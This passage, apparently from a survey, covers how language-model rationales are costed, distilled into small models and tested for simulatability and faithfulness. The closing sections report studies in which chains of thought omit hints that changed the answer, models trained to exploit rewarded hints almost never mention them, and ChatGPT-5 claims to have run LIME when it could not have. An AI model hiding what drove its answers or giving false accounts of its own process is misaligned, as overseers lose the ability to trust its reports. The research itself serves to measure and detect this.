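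Writing rationales costs more than judging them. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid crowdworkers $15 an hour. If a rationale takes one minute to write, it costs 25 cents at that rate, and the roughly 549,000 in e-SNLI's training set would cost about $137,000. Marasović and colleagues paid raters 10 cents per question to judge two explanations, usually after picking the right answer. To earn $15 an hour, a rater would have to finish each question in 24 seconds.

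Wiegreffe and colleagues also prefer judgments because researchers can combine several people's yes-or-no answers into a more reliable one and use disagreement to find careless workers, which is much harder with written explanations. They collected about 19,000 judgments per task, but a version of their filter that used one judgment per explanation needed only about 5,000. At 10 cents each, that reduces the cost from $1,900 to $500.

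Users of a small model pay for computer time rather than tokens. Marasović and colleagues rented eight NVIDIA A100 processors. Each training run took 300 steps of four examples, or 25 passes through the 48 examples. Extra test questions cost little once the model is trained, which is why Marasović and colleagues could test the small models on 350 questions per split and search properly for wordings.

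The table gives rough costs for one FEB task. The times and the processor price are assumptions, so only large differences mean much.

| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People write rationales | 1,080 at one minute each, $15 an hour | $270 |
| People rate rationales | 1,080, with three raters at 10 cents each | $324 |
| People judge explanations to train a filter | 5,000 judgments at 10 cents, once | $500 |
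| Claude Fable 5.2 writes answers and rationales | 1,080 calls with reasoning, no discounts | $61 |
| A small fine-tuned model writes them | 60 training runs of 15 minutes, $2 per processor-hour | $30 |

The cost of the model hardly matters any more for a one-off job of this size. It does matter for a service that answers millions of questions, where a small model is attractive if it can do the task well enough.

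### Distilling rationales into a small model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. The teacher usually supplies only answers. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, also used the teacher's rationales. Their teacher was PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and their students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion.

They first wrote about ten worked examples for each task, with a rationale before each answer. PaLM followed the pattern to produce a rationale and an answer for every training question. The student then learned two separate tasks from each question. With one prefix before the question, it had to output the answer, and with another prefix it had to output PaLM's rationale. Training minimised the sum of the two losses:

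$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The number λ sets the weight given to the rationales. The answers in the first loss can come from people or, if nobody has labelled the data, from the teacher.

In one example, Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet and needs enough to cover a room 11 feet by 15 feet. The additional carpet needed is (11 × 15) − 16 square feet. A student model trained only on such answers has to learn from many examples that area is length times width, while PaLM's rationale states the rule.

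The table shows results with human-labelled data. ANLI is a set of difficult inference questions, and SVAMP is a set of arithmetic problems. The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of the 220-million-weight student. The fourth gives the share of the data that student was trained on when it beat a student trained on all the labels without rationales. The last gives the smallest student that beat PaLM when trained on the full dataset.

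| Dataset | Labels only | Plus rationales from GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | Plus rationales from PaLM | Data needed | Smallest student to beat PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.38% | 89.12% | 89.51% | 12.5% | 220 million |
| ANLI | 43.58% | 48.15% | 49.58% | 25% | 770 million |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.19% | 63.25% | 63.29% | 75% | 11 billion |
| SVAMP | 62.63% | 63.00% | 65.50% | 80% | 770 million |

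The savings are large for natural language inference and modest for commonsense questions and arithmetic. The comparison with PaLM also favors the students, since PaLM saw about ten examples of each task and most students saw thousands. On e-SNLI, the smallest student beat PaLM after training on 0.1% of the data, or about 550 examples. This is probably mostly because prompted models of that period did badly at natural language inference. GPT-3 was also less accurate on e-SNLI than a fine-tuned model with 200 million weights.

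Without human labels, the students still beat PaLM on three of the four datasets. The exception was SVAMP, which has only 800 training problems. When Hsieh and colleagues added unlabelled problems from a similar dataset, the 11-billion-weight student caught up with PaLM, while a student trained on PaLM's answers alone did not.

When the student wrote the rationale and answer as one text instead of learning them as separate tasks, its accuracy on ANLI (43.50%) and CommonsenseQA (61.37%) was slightly lower than with no rationales. This agrees with the earlier finding that T5-Base loses accuracy on commonsense questions as a joint model. Separating the tasks also makes the student cheaper to run because it can answer without writing a rationale. Some other methods give the small model a rationale from the large one with each question, so their users have to keep paying for the large model.

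The teacher costs money only during training. Generating rationales for 12.5% of e-SNLI takes about 69,000 calls. At 700 input tokens and 50 output tokens per call, with no extra reasoning, that would cost about $520 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Either amount is a tiny fraction of what people would charge to write as many rationales.

Hsieh and colleagues measured the students' accuracy but not the quality of their rationales. A student can write a rationale when asked, but it learned to do so by imitating PaLM's rationales in a separate task, and nothing in the loss connects the rationales to how the student chooses its answers.

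Distillation has since moved towards longer reasoning. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 generated examples, mostly containing reasoning from the development of R1. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so distillation reduces the model size but not the number of output tokens. The video model in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* gives its rationale after the answer, so a user who wants only the answer can stop generation before the rationale begins.

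### Cheap explanations and trustworthy ones

A rationale adds little to the cost of an answer. Other explanation methods test the model directly by changing parts of the input and checking whether the answer changes, and each change requires another API call. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues, using Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets.

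Along with its answer, the model scored how much each part of the records had mattered and proposed a change to the records that would reverse the answer, rather than explaining itself in free text. These explanations are easy to test. If the high-scoring parts really mattered, the model's accuracy should fall sharply when they are removed, and if the proposed change is right, making it should reverse the answer.

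The self-explanations were unstable across prompts. The researchers asked for them with instructions only, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, or with ten worked examples. They compared how the resulting scores ranked the parts of the same records, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

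They also did worse in the tests than post hoc methods built for this task. One of these, LEMON, masks or replaces parts of the records, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple formula to the answers to estimate how much each part mattered. Another, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer changes. The table gives the results for explanations that score whole fields, such as a camera's model name.

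| Measure | Self-explanations | Post hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that remains as the top-scoring parts are removed (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Share of proposed changes that reverse the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

Post hoc methods are expensive because they run the model on many altered versions of each question. With 200 versions per question, the evaluation that cost $17.93 with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost almost $3,600.

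The researchers' hybrid, Ellmer, treats the unreliable self-explanations as guesses for a better, post hoc method to check. It collects the highest-scoring parts from all three kinds of prompt, keeps those that appear most often, and lets the post hoc method alter only those. The results were nearly as good as a full search. The researchers report a saving of up to a factor of ten in the abstract, but ten to a hundred times fewer tokens in the results section.

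Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME, the method that LEMON builds on, and gave its formulas. But LIME requires running the model many times, which ChatGPT-5 couldn't have done within a single output, and several of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next.

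These results don't carry over directly to free-text rationales. Giving numerical scores may be harder for a model than giving a reason in words. Post hoc scores, like extractive rationales, can also only point to parts of the input.

### What a larger budget can't buy

However much they pay, API users can't inspect the model's weights or internal values, which rules out several tests of faithfulness, and they may not be able to fine-tune it. OpenAI's *Pricing* says the company is winding down its fine-tuning service, which is already closed to new users. Existing users pay $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1. At 80 tokens per example, one pass through e-SNLI would cost them about $1,100. They will lose the fine-tuned model when OpenAI retires the base model.

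Users may also pay for reasoning that they can't read. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought since its first reasoning model in 2024 and offers a summary instead, but it bills for all the reasoning tokens. The summary could also leave out what mattered. Young could compare what models reason with what they tell the user because the study used open models, whose full chains of thought anyone can read.

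Results from an API model can't be repeated once the model is retired. The GPT-3 version that Marasović and colleagues used, davinci-instruct-beta, is no longer on OpenAI's price list, so nobody can rerun the $1,050 evaluation or try the prompt wordings that were too expensive to test at the time. Their T5 and UnifiedQA results can still be repeated, because anyone can download those models and train them on the same 48 examples.

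Finally, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. A small classifier trained on rationales from Claude might be acceptable where a general assistant would not be, but the boundary isn't always clear. An open teacher model avoids this problem if its licence allows such training. Hsieh and colleagues trained student models on rationales from GPT-NeoX, an open model 27 times smaller than PaLM. The students got about three-quarters of the gain that PaLM's rationales provided on ANLI and nearly all of it on CommonsenseQA, but only about an eighth on SVAMP.

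## Does a rationale help predict the model?

Even without access to a model's weights, people can check whether its rationales help an observer predict its answers. The observer, a person or another model, predicts each answer twice, first from the input alone and then with the rationale as well. Simulatability is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{Acc}(O \mid I, R) - \text{Acc}(O \mid I)$$

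Here $O$ is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. If the model answers "tasty" to the hamburger question, the observer has to predict "tasty". Hase and colleagues point out that BLEU can't make this distinction. When the model's answer is wrong, BLEU gives a higher score to a rationale for the correct answer than to one for the answer the model gave.

If an observer predicts 70 of a model's 100 answers from the questions alone, and 88 with the rationales, the simulatability is 18 percentage points.

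### Rationales that give the answer away

Those 18 points may mean very little if the rationales just repeat the answers, as T5's circular rationale for the hamburger question did. Researchers call this leakage. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. They don't consider leakage a fault, but they wanted to measure what else a rationale contributes.

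Their observer was a T5-Base model trained to predict another model's answers. During training they sometimes hid the input or the rationale, so that it learned to use either one alone. A rationale counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the rationale without the question. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the gain within each group, averaged over the two groups:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}\left[s_i(I,R)-s_i(I)\right], \qquad \text{LAS}=\frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

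Group 1 contains the $n_1$ leaking rationales and group 0 the $n_0$ others. The term $s_i(I,R)$ is 1 if the observer predicts answer $i$ correctly from the input and rationale, and 0 if not, while $s_i(I)$ is the same for the input alone. The 100 questions might divide like this:

| Rationales | Questions | Correct without rationale | Correct with rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
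| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 88 | 18 points |

The LAS is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5. The whole gain came from rationales that gave the answer away, and the others made the observer worse at predicting the model's answer.

Hase and colleagues scored human rationales and their four T5 systems this way, using a tenth of the e-SNLI training data. For the human rationales, the observer predicted the human label.

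| Source of rationales | CoS-E: observer's accuracy | CoS-E: LAS | e-SNLI: observer's accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| One network, explaining its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| One network, explaining without its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| Separate classifier, one rationale per question | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
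| Separate classifier, one rationale per choice | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

On CoS-E, the network that explained its own answer made the observer most accurate, but its LAS was about zero. The system that wrote a rationale for every choice had the highest LAS of the four and came close to the human score, given margins of error of three to four points.

Three of the researchers also did the observer's task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgments correlated fairly well with T5's on which rationales leak (0.53) but less well on whether a rationale helped (0.29). T5 also missed many leaks, since the researchers could get the answer from 87 of the 214 rationales that it had classed as not leaking.

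Crowdworkers' quality ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, showed no clear relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could get the answer from the rationale alone. The effect was small (on e-SNLI, 3.21 when the observer could and 3.02 when it could not), but it means that crowdworkers who rate plausibility are partly rewarding rationales for restating the answer.

### Predicting answers to other questions

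LAS tests each rationale on the question it explains, but someone who relies on a model wants to know how it will answer new questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore had observers read a rationale for one question and predict the model's answers to related questions, called counterfactuals.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

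The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten such follow-up questions for each rationale on StrategyQA. Three annotators judged what answer, if any, the rationale implied. They could fill gaps with common knowledge, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes" for pigs, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. If $C^*$ is the set of questions for which the rationale implies an answer, then

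$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions in } C^* \text{ where the model gives the implied answer}}{\text{questions in } C^*}$$

The researchers expected precision to be higher when a model reasoned before answering, but found no clear difference. GPT-4's precision was 83.9% when it answered first and 81.1% when it reasoned first, and GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give about 50%. As a check, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

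People also rated each rationale's plausibility. Among four rationales for the same question, the more plausible ones were no more precise (the correlation was 0.012). Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this, because different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388. Training models to write rationales that people like may therefore not improve how well those rationales predict behaviour.

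Precision has no baseline, however. An observer might have predicted many of the same answers without reading the rationale.

### Eighteen newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added the missing baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They also wanted a test that would remain useful as models improve, since newer models are less often misled by the planted hints that earlier tests relied on.

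The study used records from seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In the heart disease task, a model is given a patient's age, symptoms and test results, predicts whether the patient has the disease, and explains its prediction. The follow-up question asks about another patient from the same data who differs in at most two features. Five other models act as observers. Each is given both patients' records and the first prediction, and predicts the model's answer for the second patient with and without the explanation.

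There were 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Because a good baseline leaves less room for improvement, the researchers also report a normalized gain:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For the largest Qwen 3 model, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This gain is 10.3 of a possible 28.8 points, or 35.6%. The table lists each family's models from smallest to largest, or from cheapest to most capable where the developer doesn't publish sizes.

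| Family | Models | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 3.8, 5.3, 7.4, 8.1, 9.2, 10.3 | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 6.3, 10.8, 9.6, 10.1 | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 10.0, 9.5, 9.6 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 7.5, 9.3, 7.4 | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
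| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 7.8, 8.1 | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The gain rose steadily with model size in Qwen 3, but it leveled off after the smallest model in Gemma 3 and showed no clear trend in the proprietary models. More reasoning before the answer made little difference to the gain.

The normalized gain differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made the observers' predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it broke that principle by swerving into the men.

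Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The figure may overstate the harm, since some of those observers would have been wrong without the explanation too.

### People as observers

All five observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a StrategyQA question and predicted its answer to an altered version. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

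These accuracies are well below the precision that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-4, partly because they counted only questions that the rationale settled, whereas Hong and Roth's participants had to predict every answer. Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't address, they had little basis for a prediction, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes misled them.

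In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations, about 30 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also judged, the model observer's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance for yes-or-no questions. A gain for a model observer is therefore weak evidence that people would gain.

Model observers can also make little use of explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the labels that a text classifier would choose, such as a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so an observer that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Observers given only a description of the task and the names of the labels scored above 70% on several datasets, so they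 must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations, including free-text rationales from another model, changed their predictions little.

One remedy is to replace the label names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, which forces the observer to learn from the explanations. But this again rewards explanations that leak the prediction. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", and it beat every genuine concept-based method in the comparison. They recommend including such a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors.

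People may also use a rationale to check an answer rather than predict the next one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some with a deliberate error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct versions. With a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet more participants preferred this format than any other (26%, against 22% for plain steps). Each participant judged each format only once in this test, so the difference in false alarms reflects only a few people's answers, but the difference in finding errors is much larger.

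### Rationales compared with pointers to the text

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tests whether a model's own rationale helps an observer predict its answers better than a statement of which parts of the input mattered. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage, across 1,204 question pairs. To find the parts that mattered, the researchers altered the input and observed how the answer changed. They put the result into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o mini reword it.

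The table shows how many points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Important parts, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
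| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The plain statement of the most important sentence was several times more useful for predicting the model than the fluently reworded version or the model's own short rationale.

Chain of thought did best, but perhaps partly because it leaked the answer to the second question. In one successful case, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought states that the passage doesn't mention such an office, which practically answers the question. Mayne and colleagues found instead that, for Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the chains of thought, which were over five times longer. Their follow-up questions concerned different patients or employees, so the reasoning about one was less likely to reveal the answer for the next.

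### Is a predictive rationale faithful?

Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. But a rationale can also help an observer predict a model's answers because it contains information about the task. Suppose a model's rationale for a heart disease prediction is that chest pain during exercise is a warning sign. An observer who didn't know this will predict the model's other answers better, provided those answers mostly agree with medical knowledge, even if the first prediction actually depended on the patient's age.

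To test the objection that any plausible explanation might help, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, except for Gemini, where they used both models.

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
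| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanation than from another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models then gave different answers for a follow-up employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

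However, another model's explanation retained 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. Some of the benefit came from correcting a bias in the observers. When the model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. The test doesn't prove that the shared part is unfaithful, since models that give the same answer may have the same reasons for it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern for chain of thought. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when observers were predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when they were predicting the other two models. The paper attributes most of the gain to information about the task.

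Even the advantage of a model's own explanation may have another cause, since the same weights produce the explanation and all the answers. If a model tends to treat job tenure as important, this tendency can show up in its explanation and in its next answer, even if something else decided the first answer. Conversely, a faithful explanation doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the model's answers. Chen and colleagues note that a model's full set of weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but people couldn't use it.

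Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests measure how the output changes when the input does, on the assumption that a changed answer reflects changed reasoning. But language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a missing comma can change an answer. They may also answer from what they learned in training even after a test removes the relevant words, and unnatural test inputs can provoke refusals or other odd behaviour.

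Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote, but these objections apply to it too. Mayne and colleagues answer some of them. They used real records instead of artificial edits, and they estimated how well an observer could do if it knew each model's most common answer to every question. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with normalized gains of about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. Three versions of the prompt gave similar gains for Qwen 3 32B (26% to 30%), but they differed only in the role assigned to the model, such as physician or cardiologist.

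Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models have any access to the process that produces their answers. They would rather judge self-explanations by how well these help people make decisions, for example by giving a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

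## Does a rationale name what changed the answer?

A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and is asked why. It chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit" and explains that staying late is generous. A researcher then inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model switches to "to take credit". Nothing else in the question changed, so the inserted word caused the switch. A faithful rationale for the new answer would mention the secrecy, for example by pointing out that someone who hides the extra work may be planning to claim the result. A rationale that discussed only Jordan's ambition would be unfaithful because it would omit the secrecy.

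*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the counterfactual test. For each insertion, the researcher records whether the answer changed (influence) and whether the new rationale refers to the insertion (mention). Unlike simulatability, the test doesn't need an observer to guess the model's answers. It leaves the rationale unedited, so it works whether the model explains before or after answering.

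### Inserting words into the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They applied it to T5-Base models in the four arrangements that Hase and colleagues had compared, two with a single network for answering and explaining and two with a separate classifier. They searched for influential words in two ways. The random search inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The trained search used another T5-Base model, trained to fill gaps in the input with words that suit a given label, to propose insertions that might change the answer. Each search tried four candidates in each of four positions.

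The researchers counted a question as a failure if an insertion changed the answer and the new rationale contained none of the inserted words. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is correct because the man's suit is black. But its rationale was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

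The table combines both searches and gives the range across the four arrangements.

| Dataset | Questions where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unmentioned insertion | Failures as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61% to 67% | 49% to 58% | 31% to 37% |
| CoS-E | 57% to 67% | 82% to 88% | 49% to 59% |
| ComVE | 58% to 63% | 74% to 84% | 43% to 52% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They tried up to 32 insertions per question, and a longer search would probably have found more failures. The figures for CoS-E may also be high partly because many of its human rationales contain little information about the question, so a model that imitates them would rarely mention an inserted word.

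None of the four arrangements did consistently better than the others. This counts against the idea that a shared network ties the rationale to the reasoning behind the answer.

In a second test, the researchers turned the rationale into a new input and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. For one pair, the model had answered "neutral" with the rationale "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment". This test found failures on 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI pairs and 23% to 40% of ComVE questions. The e-SNLI figure is low partly because the researchers could build new inputs only from rationales that fitted a known template and contained two full sentences, which were 39% to 45% of the total.

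### Why the unchanged answers matter too

The 2023 word-insertion test covers only insertions that changed the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* pointed out in 2024 that a model could therefore pass every time by copying the entire question into its rationale. Such a rationale mentions every influential word without showing which words were influential.

To learn anything from a mention, the reader needs influential words to appear more often than words that made no difference. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, measure this with Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention over all insertions:

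$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \text{corr}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{M}$ is 1 if the new rationale mentions it and 0 otherwise. The letters $a$ to $d$ are the counts in a table of the four possible outcomes. A hundred insertions might divide like this:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
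|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | $a$ = 12 | $b$ = 8 | 20 |
| Did not change it | $c$ = 10 | $d$ = 70 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \frac{12 \times 70 - 8 \times 10}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 22 \times 78}} = \frac{760}{1657} \approx 0.46$$

The 2023 test would use only the top row and give a score of 60%, the share of influential insertions that the rationales mention. If the model copied the whole question into every rationale, that score would rise to 100%, but the mentions would no longer vary with influence, which researchers count as a correlation of zero. A model that mentioned half of all insertions at random would score 50% on the 2023 test and also have a Phi-CCT of zero. A perfect Phi-CCT of 1 requires the model to mention every influential insertion and no others.

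*The Probabilities Also Matter* proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which measures how much the model's answer probabilities shift instead of whether the answer changed. Many APIs don't provide those probabilities, but Siegel and colleagues found that a simpler version, Phi-CCT, accounts for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, while the 2023 test accounts for 9%.

Phi-CCT also has a weakness, because the score depends on how often insertions change answers. In the example above, the rationales mention 60% of influential insertions and 12.5% of the others. If those rates stayed the same but only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, as Siegel and colleagues found for a large Qwen model on ComVE, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.46 to about 0.17. When influence is this rare, unnecessary mentions far outnumber useful ones, even if the rate of unnecessary mentions is low. Short rationales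 mention less of everything, so they tend to get higher scores.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another measure, F-AUROC. They ask a model for rationales of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the share of influential insertions that the rationales mention against the share of other insertions that they mention. F-AUROC is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 is perfect. If the two rates in the example were the only point on the plot, F-AUROC would be 0.74, no matter how rare influential insertions were.

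### Model size and instruction tuning

Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into examples from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, then had a language model pick out the 5% that sounded most natural. They tested 75 models, with 500 million to 72 billion weights, using 20,000 insertions for each dataset.

Even the largest models sometimes gave rationales that left out the inserted word that had changed their answer. In one e-SNLI pair, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, with the rationale that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the rationale that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The second rationale doesn't mention "greyish",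 and it contradicts the first.

On average, though, larger models did better. F-AUROC rose with size within each model family, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the tasks.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow users' requests, had no such consistent effect. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on ECQA, but models without this training scored higher on e-SNLI. The models without it imitated the human rationales in their prompts, which are long in ECQA and short in e-SNLI and ComVE. Longer rationales mentioned more influential words but also more irrelevant ones. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have mainly changed how much the models mentioned, not how well they distinguished influential words from irrelevant ones.

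### Hints that suggest an answer

A random adjective rarely changes a good model's answer, so many researchers insert a hint that points to a particular answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested chain of thought this way in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased few-shot prompts, for instance by changing where the correct answers appeared in the examples or by attributing an answer to an authority. This shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned the biases.

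In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average, so they weren't too short to include it. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

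Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint, then again with each of six types of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. On average, models switched on 20.2% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B) of hinted questions, so planted hints still change answers in open models from 2026.

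Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. Of the 10,276 influenced answers, 69.7% had a chain of thought that did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study.

DeepSeek-R1 had not necessarily become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company that ran the model may have used an updated version. The judging also differed, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much that matters. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the results of searching the same chains of thought for typical phrases, such as "the professor suggested".

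| Claim in the hint | Phrase search finds a mention | Judge finds that the answer relied on it |
|---|---|---|
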